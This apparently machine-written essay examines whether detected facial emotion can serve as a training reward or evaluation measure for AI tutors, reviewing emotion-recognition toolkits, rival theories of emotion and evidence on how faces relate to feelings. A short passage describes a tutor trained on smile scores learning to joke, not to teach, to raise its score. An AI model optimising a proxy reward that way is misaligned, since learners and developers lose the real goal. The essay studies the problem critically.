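# Using detected emotion as a training or evaluation signal for AI

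## How a facial expression becomes a training or evaluation signal

Facial emotion recognition software assigns an emotion, or a score for one, to a picture of a face. Some researchers and companies want to use this output to improve AI systems. Developers can use it as a training signal, so that a system learns to do more of whatever makes people look pleased, or as a measure of quality, to compare two systems by how people look while using them. The label or score is the detected emotion. It can differ from the felt emotion, which is the state the person is in and which researchers usually check by asking.

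A tutoring assistant might teach fractions to a student while a laptop webcam films the student's face. After each explanation, a program measures how much the student smiled, and the developer trains the assistant to give more explanations like those that preceded bigger smiles. Nobody has to define a good explanation or ask the student for a rating.

Researchers have built parts of this tutor. *MathBuddy* (2025) describes a maths tutor that estimates a student's emotion from text and face, then challenges a student who seems positive or neutral and tries to motivate one who seems negative. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills* (2016), Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues built a robot that used each child's detected emotion to learn how to respond to that child.

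### From the webcam to a score

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit in enough detail to follow a single webcam frame through it. One network finds the face, draws a box around it and straightens it to a standard position. Another marks landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes (the datasets behind the toolkit mark 68 or 98 per face). A third, first trained to recognise individual people, turns the picture into a long list of numbers, which the toolkit joins to the landmark positions. Separate modules then use the joined list to estimate action units, gaze direction and an emotion. Without a graphics card, the toolkit takes 38 milliseconds per frame, or about 26 frames a second, which is fast enough to follow a student live.

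An action unit is one numbered movement of the face. The numbering comes from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, building on a scheme by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. Action unit 12 pulls the lip corners into a smile, 6 raises the cheeks, and 4 lowers the brows. A trained human coder can break almost any expression into these units and grade each from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). Companion tables, not the codes themselves, link the units to emotions, for instance happiness to units 6 and 12, and anger to 4, 5, 7 and 23. These links are a further claim about what the movements mean, so one could reject them and still use the coding.

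In OpenFace 3.0, the emotion module takes the same joined list of numbers as the action-unit module and directly picks one of eight labels (neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or contempt). It doesn't use the detected action units, so nothing in the design forces "happiness" and action unit 12 to appear together. For action units, Hu and colleagues report F1 scores of 59 to 62 out of 100 on two standard datasets, depending on the version; F1 falls with both false alarms and misses. For emotions, the toolkit's label matched the label in AffectNet, a collection of about a million face images, on 60% of faces, against 65% for the best specialised model in their comparison and 12.5% for blind guessing. The 60% figure measures agreement with the dataset's labels, not how often the toolkit correctly identified what people felt.

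Many toolkits also report valence and arousal, either instead of named emotions or alongside them. Valence is how pleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. A quietly content student would have positive valence and low arousal, while a student panicking before a test would have negative valence and high arousal. Both scales usually run from -1 to 1, according to the review of such software in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026). For one cropped picture of a face, the toolkit in *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026) returns 25 numbers: a probability for each of seven expression categories and 16 action units, and one value each for valence and arousal.

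Designers must still reduce these readings to one number per explanation, and how they do so is a matter of judgement. They can use the average smile over the explanation or the peak, and they must decide how many seconds to measure. People's resting faces also differ a good deal. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used viewers' expressions to train a program that draws sketches, and they accounted for this difference by measuring each expression against the same viewer's average. Under a rule like that, a student who grins all evening would not raise the tutor's score, but a faint smile from a student who rarely smiles would raise it a lot.

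*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a hand-made table to turn a student's facial expression into words. The program takes the highest value that each action unit reaches in a clip of the student and looks it up in the table. A value of 1.7 for unit 12 becomes "moderately smiles", and anything above 2.8 becomes "strongly smiles". The team set these thresholds through internal discussion and by trying the software on themselves. The description then goes into the prompt of a language model that acts as the tutor. Unlike the fractions tutor's smile score, it informs only the next reply and isn't used for training. Five human raters judged that tutors with the description responded better to the student's expression than tutors without it. However, a language model played each student and chose from clips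 in which volunteers had imitated expressions on instruction. Feng and colleagues did not test whether real students would learn more and leave that to future work.

### Reward and evaluation measure

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number comes back, and training makes the actions that brought high numbers more likely. That number is the reward. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes it as usually a single value that assesses the quality of the action, without any indication of what the correct action would have been. Over a whole session the system learns to increase the expected value of a sum:

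r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For the tutor, r₀ is the smile score after the first explanation, r₁ the score after the second, and so on. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later smiles count for less. The sum doesn't measure what the student has learned about fractions. The designer wants the student to learn but can't measure learning from second to second, so the designer uses the smile as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the wanted one.

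The developer can also use the same score to evaluate the tutor without changing it. The developer gives version A to 200 students and version B to another 200, then compares the groups' average smile scores. A bad proxy does limited damage in this case because it only produces a wrong comparison, and the developer may have other evidence to check it against. In training, the tutor itself changes in whatever direction raises the score, so it learns to joke if jokes raise the score faster than clearer explanations do.

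### Four things a detector might detect

Suppose the student smiles after the third explanation and the software returns "happiness, 0.8". A company selling the software could mean at least four things by that number, and each needs a different check.

| What the software is supposed to detect | In the example | How one would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A facial movement | The lip corners went up | A trained coder looks at the video |
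| The emotion an onlooker would name | Most people would call this face happy | Show the clip to onlookers and ask them |
| The emotion felt | The student is pleased | Ask the student how they feel |
| The person's opinion of the AI's output | The student thinks the explanation was good | Ask for a rating, or offer a choice between two explanations |

Whether the student has understood fractions is a further matter again, and only a test of fractions will settle it.

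Software makers make some of these distinctions. Wu and colleagues separate observable facial behaviour from inner states, describe automatic pain estimation as predicting the pain that observers perceive, and treat the personality that observers see in a face as a different target from the person's real one. But they classify expression labels such as "happiness" as observable behaviour, alongside landmarks and action units, although happiness is an emotion and can't be observed the way a raised lip corner can. It is easy to slip from the first row of the table to the third because the same word is used for both.

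Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that a reaction may come some time after the event that caused it or in anticipation of one. Jaques and colleagues noticed that their viewers smiled at the mere idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces in the webcam feed. A detector that reported those smiles would have been right about the movement, and quite possibly about the feeling, but its reports would have contained no information about the quality of the sketch.

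### Why people want the signal anyway

Facial expressions appeal to developers mainly because they can provide feedback without asking users for it. Developers who train language models on human preferences need people to state those preferences, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. A student who never clicks a rating button may still frown at a confusing explanation. Cui and colleagues call such reactions implicit feedback, meaning evaluative signals that people give off naturally without trying to communicate them to the system, and stress that collecting them puts no extra burden on the person.

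Implicit signals may also capture information that ratings and text miss. A student who types nothing gives a text-only tutor almost no information, and a rating at the end of a lesson doesn't show which sentence caused the confusion. Chang and colleagues offer some evidence that involuntary behaviour carries extra information. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 paid workers who were reading answers from language models. A model that used only the text predicted with 55% accuracy which of two answers a worker preferred, when chance would give 50%. Adding mouse and gaze data raised the accuracy to 64%. That is a real gain from a low base, but it comes from gaze and mouse movements, and the study mentions facial expressions only as something future assistants might use. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over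 the same stretch of time, and perhaps harder to interpret, and they want to use it as a complement.

In 1995, Rosalind Picard of MIT defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". In *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalls that people at first found the idea laughable. *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), from the MIT Media Lab, proposed machines that adapt to a user's frustration, confusion, disliking or interest. Using the detected emotion as a reward goes further, because it changes the machine's behaviour permanently.

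### The argument in six premises

For the smile score to be a sound reward for the fractions tutor, six things have to be true.

1. Categories: happiness, frustration and the other emotions that the software names exist as distinct kinds of state, so that there is something for a label to be right about.
2. Expression: a happy student usually smiles (reliability), and a student who isn't happy seldom does (specificity).
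3. Labels: the pictures that taught the detector carry labels for that emotion, and not for something else, such as a stranger's guess about a posed face.
4. Transfer: a detector that does well on those pictures also does well on this student, in bad light, in front of a cheap webcam.
5. Relevance: the smile is a reaction to the explanation, and students smile more at the explanations the designer wants, which here means the ones that teach.
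6. Optimisation: the link between smiles and good explanations survives once training has changed the tutor to produce more smiles.

Evaluation needs only the first five, while training needs all six. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because a developer who builds fifty versions and keeps the highest-scoring one has already begun to optimise for the score.

None of the premises has to hold perfectly. If the detector misreads faces at random, averaging over many students cancels much of the error, and a noisy score can still rank two tutors correctly. Averaging doesn't remove an error that consistently favors one tutor, as would happen if version A told jokes and version B didn't. Some designs also rely less on particular premises. For example, software that reports only valence doesn't depend on happiness and anger being distinct kinds of state, though it still depends on pleasantness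 showing in the face.

A reaction mapping goes further and tries to do without the first three premises altogether. Cui and colleagues filmed people watching a simulated vehicle whose earnings determined the viewers' pay. Software extracted the action units and head movements, and a neural network learned to predict, from a short window of those movements, which reward the vehicle had just received. The procedure uses no emotion words. It can work whether or not happiness is a real category or a smile expresses it, as long as one pattern of movement tends to go with gains and another with losses. Cui and colleagues define the agent's goal as maximising the person's reward function, which the agent cannot observe, and they treat the face as evidence about that function. In the fractions tutor, by contrast, the smile score is itself the reward.

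Such a mapping still depends on software that detects the movements correctly, and it does not settle the questions of transfer, relevance and optimisation. The experiment's design did more to secure relevance than any other premise. The observers sat in an isolated room, kept their attention on the vehicle and had money at stake. A student at home may be distracted by a phone or a sibling, and has no stake in the tutor's score.

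## Basic emotions and the rival accounts of facial expression

A detector that returns "happiness, 0.8" can be right only if happiness is a distinct kind of state. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, write that researchers agree on little except that emotions should be studied. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, leads one side of the dispute, but her opponents also see no consensus. Cowen, in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, attributes the disagreement to datasets that he thinks were too small and too constrained to decide between the theories.

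### Basic emotion theory

Basic emotion theory holds that evolution shaped a small set of distinct emotions because each gave an advantage against a particular kind of threat. Each is supposed to have its own universal signal, physiology and function. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025) report in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* that theorists in this tradition agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Ekman's list adds surprise. In the version that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed in the 1960s, an "affect program" for each emotion makes the heart race, produces the feeling and moves the face. If he was right, a fear detector has a definite target, the fear program, and facial movement is one of that program's effects.

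The theory's most famous evidence comes from the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Americans and Europeans might agree about faces because they have seen the same films, so agreement from people who had not seen them would be much stronger evidence. In 1967 Ekman took flash cards to the Fore people of Okapa, whose isolation made them his ideal test subjects (Crawford, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*). In a study published in 1971, he and Wallace Friesen told each participant a short story, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked which photograph showed that person's face. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. The Fore mostly picked the expected photograph, although the adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

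Many other studies use a list of words instead of a story. The participant sees a posed face and picks the best match from words such as "sad", "surprised" and "happy". According to an article on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, and people in eastern cultures do so less often. Barrett accepts that researchers have replicated this finding many times, but she argues that small changes to the task make the evidence disappear.

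James Russell of Boston College has made this criticism since 1994. In *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015), he argues that the task measures matching, because the experimenter has already told participants that the face expresses one of the listed emotions. It can't show that anyone would think of the word unprompted. The usual design also raises scores because the faces are posed and exaggerated, they appear without voice, body or situation, and each participant sees the whole series and can compare the faces. Scores fall sharply when observers see spontaneous faces.

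Participants can also reach the expected answer by elimination. Russell and his collaborators had children and adults match several standard faces with standard labels, then showed them a new face and a list that included the made-up label "pax". Participants chose "pax" for the new face, presumably because they had not yet used that label. Russell thinks elimination could explain the high scores for some emotion labels, though not for all.

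Defenders can reply that people everywhere do better than chance. Russell accepts this but points out that nobody predicted random guessing. A Fore listener who could only distinguish pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would always pick the smile over two scowls, and so would beat chance by a wide margin on the happy stories without having a category for happiness.

Emotion detectors that sort faces into categories also use a closed list of labels. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The figures add up to 100% because the program divides its whole answer among the labels it has. A face that expressed curiosity would have received some mixture of the same labels.

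Other evidence for the theory is less decisive than it first looks. Van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Ulf Dimberg's team showed happy, neutral and angry faces for 30 milliseconds and immediately replaced each with a neutral face, so that viewers did not consciously see the first one. The viewers' facial muscles still reacted differently to happy and angry faces. This is good evidence that some facial reactions are fast and involuntary. But happy and angry faces also differ in valence, so a theory without basic emotions could predict the same result. Van Heijst and colleagues also report that researchers have found no specific pattern of bodily arousal for anger as a whole, only for subtypes such as anger in self-defence, and that reviews of brain imaging have reached different conclusions despite drawing on some of the same studies.

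Cultures differ in how much emotion people show. Ekman explained this with display rules, which are learned norms about when to show an expression. Under these rules, a person may feel an emotion but hide it. Display rules surely exist, since people do keep straight faces at funerals. But Russell objects that the theory becomes impossible to refute if researchers invoke the rules after the fact, for example by assuming that a display rule intervened whenever a happy person doesn't smile. To test the theory, researchers have to specify the rule before they look at the faces.

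Present-day defenders of basic emotion theory make narrower claims than their critics sometimes suggest. In a co-written HuffPost reply to Barrett, the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner insists that Darwin never called all facial expressions universal, only a specific set that Darwin had studied. Scientific American reports that researchers in Ekman's camp also accept considerable variation around the "gold standard" expression for each emotion. These narrower claims make the theory more plausible but less useful to a designer who wants to infer a person's emotional state from a single face.

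Basic emotion theorists also disagree about which emotions are basic. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* reports lists of two to ten categories. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of seven includes Seeking, Lust and Care, none of which is among the eight labels of OpenFace 3.0, the toolkit described earlier. A detector's labels therefore follow one theorist's list among several.

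### Dozens of emotions with blurred edges

Alan Cowen, who worked with Keltner at Berkeley and later founded Hume AI, keeps the idea that specific emotions organise what people feel and express, but drops the short list of basic emotions and the sharp boundaries between them. In his semantic space theory, a semantic space is a map of emotional states, defined by how many distinct dimensions it has, how states are distributed along them (in separate clusters or in blends), and which concepts, such as "amusement" or "pleasantness", describe it best.

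Researchers map emotions by collecting judgments of thousands of expressions or experiences and working out statistically how many separate kinds of meaning the judgments contain. Cowen reports more than 25 emotions with distinct profiles of behaviour, though fear blends into surprise with no clear boundary. He also finds that specific concepts such as amusement explain the data better than valence and arousal do. He estimates that the few emotions and stereotyped pictures psychologists usually study capture only about 30% of the information that emotional expressions and concepts convey.

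The best-known test of the approach is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), which they wrote with four researchers at Google and which *Nature* carried in its first issues of 2021. The team asked whether the same kinds of face turn up in the same kinds of situation around the world. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* sets out the steps:

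1. English-speaking raters in India made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long.
2. The team used these ratings to train a neural network to label faces with 16 terms, such as "amusement", "pain", "doubt" and "triumph".
3. A second network assigned social contexts to three million videos from 144 countries, using 653 contexts that ranged from weddings to weight lifting.
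4. The team then measured how strongly each facial label went with each context in each of 12 world regions, and compared the regions.

The patterns were similar. "Amusement" was associated with practical jokes, and "pain" with weight lifting. The second network might have used people's faces to identify the context, which would have made the result circular. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another three million videos, with contexts taken only from the accompanying text, and found a slightly weaker similarity.

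According to Cowen's summary, the associations between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved across the regions. Anwar restated this in a University of California news report as a different claim, that people from different cultures share about 70% of the facial expressions they use in response to different situations. If "amusement" faces appeared in 5% of practical-joke videos and 1% of all other videos in every region, the association would be perfectly preserved, even though 95% of the practical-joke videos would contain no such face.

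Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Nature*, welcomed the use of video and context but objected to the labels. The raters all came from one country and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing movements such as a scowl, so the network could have learned their beliefs about who feels what. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) explains that the labels were meant to sample how an average person would perceive an expression, so the network was trained to predict perceptions. Cowen admits that it also made errors, such as labelling anyone wearing sunglasses as expressing pride, and that the team discarded many of its outputs as a result.

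The objection doesn't invalidate the whole study. If "triumph" were renamed "pattern 14", it would still be informative that pattern 14 appears at sports events on several continents, provided that the network was responding to faces and not to something like sunglasses. But there would be no grounds for saying that the people felt triumphant. Cowen agrees, and told Scientific American that the team doesn't know what people feel from their facial movements and doesn't claim to infer it.

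Later work from the same group answers part of Barrett's criticism. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 participants in six countries imitated expressions from 4,659 photographs and rated each one, in their own language, on 48 emotions and mental states. The team trained a neural network to predict these meanings from the facial movements while ignoring the person's appearance and surroundings, and found 28 distinct dimensions. The study addresses the earlier reliance on a single country and English labels, but it still measures what people take a copied expression to mean, and the researchers still chose the 48 terms.

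A study of spontaneous reactions gets closer to felt emotion. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported what they felt, producing 45,231 recorded reactions. Facial movement predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported experience. Many movements accompanied similar experiences but differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions, which is the kind of cultural difference that display rules describe. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, the full report, explains that a neural network also measured 31 action units and five other actions, such as a hand over the face, to show which movements lay behind each dimension. Of the evidence for specific emotions in the face, this study is the most relevant to an AI designer because it compares faces with what people said they felt.

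### Constructionism

Russell and Barrett both think that the search for each emotion's signature rests on a mistaken assumption. On their view, the mind and brain construct each emotional episode as it happens from more general ingredients, including bodily feeling, past experience and the situation. They therefore reject the idea that a program for anger moves the face.

Russell accepts that people get angry but denies that "anger" names a single thing that causes the racing heart, the shouting and the frown. He thinks each of these has its own partly independent cause, and that people group them under one word much as ancient astronomers grouped unrelated stars into constellations. In 1995 he proposed that people everywhere see others in terms of valence and arousal and infer the specific emotion from context, a view he calls minimal universality. The way small children label faces fits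 this fairly well. A typical young three-year-old uses one word, usually "angry", for the standard faces of fear, anger, sadness and disgust.

In Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, as van Heijst and colleagues summarise it, the brain's main job is to keep the body's internal state in balance. The brain constantly interprets signals from the body using concepts learned from experience, and some of those interpretations are emotions. In an example from the 2024 review *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion*, a brain that anticipates a bear and the bad feelings an attack would bring may construct the experience as fear.

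For the first premise, the most useful part of Barrett's theory is its distinction between categories whose members look alike and categories that depend on people's purposes. Apples are the first kind. Weeds are the second, since a dandelion is a weed in a lawn, food in a salad and a flower in a bouquet. Barrett and Lida regard emotion categories as more like weeds. On this view anger is real, but its instances may share a goal or a meaning without sharing any facial movement. If so, a better camera wouldn't be enough to identify anger from a face. The software would also need information about the person's situation, just as it would need information about the garden to tell whether a dandelion is a weed.

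The strongest evidence for this view concerns how people read faces. In a 1996 experiment, James Carroll and Russell paired the standard fear face with a description of a situation that would make someone angry, and observers judged the person to be angry. Russell had expected observers to rely on the face at least for valence, or whether the emotion is pleasant. He reports that he was wrong, because later experiments showed that context overrides the face there too. In a study that TNW describes, volunteers who saw only actors' faces made judgments that did not reliably match those of people who also saw the scenario each actor was performing. When people in remote societies sorted photographs of faces into piles, their piles fitted Western emotion categories less well than Americans' piles did.

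Most of this concerns onlookers, though, and the theory is about the person who has the emotion. People could misread faces badly even if each emotion had its own circuit in the brain. The 2024 review similarly objects that constructionists have relied on studies of what emotion words mean, because scientists understand too little about how the brain would construct an emotion to examine it directly. Some of the evidence on words does not support them. Van Heijst and colleagues cite an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories for which English has no word, and supplying a label did not help them learn. A constructionist review of brain imaging found no single region specific to fear, anger, disgust or sadness, but basic emotion researchers have since stopped looking for one.

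Constructionists answer that they expect structured variation and try to model how responses change with the person, situation and culture. They also argue by analogy that, since psychologists already accept that the brain constructs memories and perceptions from simpler processes, emotion would be a strange exception. The analogy makes the theory reasonable but doesn't prove it. Nautilus' *How Does Your Brain Know a Cat Is a Cat?*, a 2026 interview with Barrett, describes her work on emotion as a subject of active debate.

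### Faces as messages

Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, set out in 1994, treats facial movements as signals to an audience about what the person is likely to do next, and on what conditions. A smile may invite someone to carry on, and a scowl may warn them to stop. Either can occur with or without the emotion people associate with it.

Part of the case is evolutionary. An animal that automatically displayed its fear to an enemy would put itself at a serious disadvantage, so natural selection should favour signals that serve the sender, including deceptive ones. The other part comes from observation. In a 1979 study, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston watched bowlers to separate the effects of happiness from those of company, since the two usually occur together. Bowlers who had reason to be happy but were not interacting with anyone rarely smiled.

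One objection to Fridlund's account is that people smile at pleasant thoughts when they are alone. Fridlund replied that they may be physically alone but still have somebody in mind. This reply is as hard to test as an unspecified display rule, since one can always suppose an imagined audience. Fridlund's 1991 experiment gave the idea some testable content by varying how social it was to watch a pleasant film. People smiled more when they believed that a friend was watching the same film elsewhere, although they did not report being happier.

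Carlos Crivelli, who has developed the view with Fridlund, studied it with colleagues in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea. They showed islanders the face that Western researchers code as fear. According to the summary in *The relational ground of emotion*, the islanders read it as threat or aggression. The result undermines the claim that this face has one meaning everywhere. It does not by itself show that Trobrianders, or anyone else, make the face to threaten, because the study tested how people interpret the expression, not when they produce it. The result still matters for emotion detection, because a system might be built to comfort users when it detects fear, and comfort would be an inappropriate response to a threat.

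Russell notes that the various accounts could in principle all be partly true, since faces also move when people speak, concentrate or feel pain. Researchers have to test whether emotion still predicts facial movements once they separate it from the things that usually accompany it, and Russell reads the evidence as showing that it does so only weakly.

### The attempt at a truce

Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two main camps using the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about any trait: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. They found that basic emotion theory concentrates on how emotions evolved and constructionism on how they work, and that in both theories emotions help an animal respond well to its circumstances. They concluded that basic emotion theory explains emotion, while constructionism explains feeling. A forum essay, *Lisa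 Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, proposes a similar division between innate behaviours, which it places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learned emotion concepts in the cortex.

If this were right, detectors would be harder to check. A student's own report would be evidence about the feeling, so a detector's output could conflict with it and still be right about the emotion. Checking the detector would then require another way to establish what the emotion was, and there is no agreed bodily or neural test for that.

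In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and 14 colleagues (2025) reject the proposed reconciliation. They say that the split between objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. If they are right, one more experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute.

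In 2026 Barrett and colleagues argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that machine learning had not settled the dispute, although it had seemed that a large enough model might find the natural groupings in the data without favoring either side. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they examined machine learning studies from both camps and found that the models reproduced the assumptions and examples that the researchers had built in.

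A classifier trained on 16 emotion labels will sort new faces into those 16, and its success shows that the labels can be learned, not that they mark real divisions. Barrett's group had raised this problem before. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) asked whether classifiers guided by emotion labels can discover psychological categories at all, and compared them with methods that receive no labels. Cowen's group can fairly respond that its newer models work out the number of dimensions from the ratings, but those ratings still consist of emotion words. According to InternetUA, the proposed remedy is for researchers to test the same varied data, including voice, words and context, under rival theories. Barrett is a party to the dispute she was judging, but both camps could accept that proposal.

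### What each account would let a designer measure

The first premise is therefore unsettled, and it is weakest in the form many detectors rely on, a closed list of seven or eight labels. Constructionists deny that the labeled emotions have fixed expressions. Cowen is far more sympathetic to emotion categories but thinks the traditional few miss most of the information.

Under basic emotion theory, the designer of the fractions tutor could hope to measure an emotional state such as happiness, anger or fear. The usual list of emotions is a poor fit, because a tutor mostly needs to know whether the student is confused, interested or bored. Semantic space theory fits better because its categories include confusion and doubt. It would give the designer a profile of graded scores, such as a lot of "doubt" with a little "amusement". Judging by the *Nature* study, those scores describe how the face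 would look to a rater. The designer would need self-reports from students before treating the scores as measures of what students feel.

Russell's minimal universality suggests rating a face on scales of valence and arousal, which avoids the dispute over emotion categories. But the experiments in which context overrode the face in judgments of valence are evidence against reading even pleasantness from a cropped picture. Barrett and Lida have also moved away from treating valence and arousal as the basic components of emotion, and now describe them as features the brain computes while making sense of a situation.

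Fridlund and Crivelli would say that the camera picks up a social signal, and that its meaning depends on whether the student treats the tutor as someone to signal to. A chatty tutor with a face and a name might get more smiles than a plain text box that explains fractions equally well. A polite student might smile to end the lesson.

Under Barrett's theory, software cannot read emotion from the face alone. It could still learn what a given facial movement tends to go with in a particular setting if it also had the student's words, voice, task and past reactions. The designer would have to give up on a happiness detector that works on any face, which is what most toolkits offer.

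## How much a facial movement says about a feeling

Even if happiness is a distinct state, the fractions tutor's smile score depends on the second premise, that happy students usually smile and other students seldom do. Researchers can test this premise without first deciding which theory of emotion is right. They put people into an emotional state, or find them in one, and record their facial movements.

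*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest assessment of that research. Barrett has taken a side in the dispute over theories, but her four co-authors included a neuroscientist and a computer vision specialist, and the team set out to judge whether the evidence supports the way people use it, whichever theory is right. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise because researchers have studied these about ten times as often as any others.

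### Four conditions for reading a feeling from a face

Most experiments run in the opposite direction from a detector. An experimenter makes people happy and counts the smiles, which gives p(smile | happy), the probability of a smile given happiness. A detector sees the smile and needs p(happy | smile). The two can be very different, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball. Barrett and colleagues call the step from smile to happiness a reverse inference, and they set four conditions for it:

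- Reliability: people in the emotion make the expected facial movement more often than chance would predict, and preferably most of the time.
- Specificity: people seldom make that movement when they are in some other state, including states that aren't emotions, such as indigestion.
- Generalisability: both results hold up in new studies, outside the laboratory and in other populations.
- Validity: there is independent evidence that the person really is in the emotion.

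They count a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. They carried these bands over from a different kind of study, in which people labeled pictures of faces, so "weak" is a convention.

Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because there is no agreed bodily test for an emotion. Researchers instead compare faces with people's own reports, onlookers' judgments, or the emotion the experimenter assumes a situation causes, such as fear at the sight of a spider. The lack of a test matters less to the tutor's designer than to a theorist, since it would be enough for the designer to know what the student would say if asked.

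### What faces do during emotions

For adults in industrialised countries, the 2019 review relies on an analysis that pooled 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. An earlier, smaller version of the analysis found that every emotion except fear produced its expected expression more often than chance.

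The final version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) separates complete expressions from partial ones. On average, the complete expression accompanied the emotion in 13% of episodes, or 23% when partial expressions were also counted. In studies that measured intensity, the average correlation between how strongly people said they felt the emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied more between samples than a single underlying rate would explain.

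Field studies have found similar results. In two studies, researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match and looked for the Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise along with the lip corners. Psychologists have long taken this smile as the sign of real happiness. In the first study, 8 of 55 winners made one, all while interacting with someone, and in the second, 25 of 119 did. Engaging with an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

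People come much closer to the textbook faces when they pose. One team asked students in Canada and Gabon to show a friend what they felt, and another asked students in five countries to act out short scenarios. For anger, fear and surprise, the poses matched the textbook faces at moderate to strong rates. But *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* found that the match depends on the instructions. Participants who copied photographs produced all the target expressions clearly, while those who worked from written scenarios did so only for happiness and surprise. A pose shows what someone believes an emotion looks like, and that belief may come from films and emoji.

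Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence for each population as follows.

| Whose faces | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in industrialised countries, spontaneous, in the laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
| The same, in everyday settings | Weak | Unknown |
| The same, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, spontaneous | Unknown | Unknown |
| The same, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
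| Infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

The fourth row is empty because the team could not find any study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a remote society, although the claim of universality is largely about such people. The fifth row rests on very little evidence. Ekman filmed Fore people posing the face that would go with a story, then showed the films of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73% of the happy poses and 68% of the sad ones, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Random guessing would give about 17%.

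The infant studies show how easily researchers' assumptions can get into their data. In 1983 a team gave seven-month-olds a cookie, took it away, saw them scowl and concluded that babies of that age express anger. The babies could equally have been confused or upset, and the same team later decided that these facial movements went with distress in general.

The "Unknown" entries for specificity matter most for a detector. Most studies report how often angry people scowl, but not how often people who aren't angry do. Without the second number, nobody can calculate how likely a scowling person is to be angry.

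Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but they object to treating any of these expressions as diagnostic of an emotion. They think much of the remaining variation in facial movements may have meaning that depends on the situation. In their view, a weak link between emotion and expression suggests that influences the experiments did not measure, such as who else is present, also affect how the face moves.

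### Is 0.30 a small number?

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on the meta-analysis, accepts its figures but rejects its conclusion. It points out that the link is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three quarters of the pooled results from social psychology and personality research. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that followed the same person through several states and, from their main analysis of happiness, studies of amusement. It argues that including these would have made the link stronger.

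I think both sides can be right, because they are comparing the number with different things.

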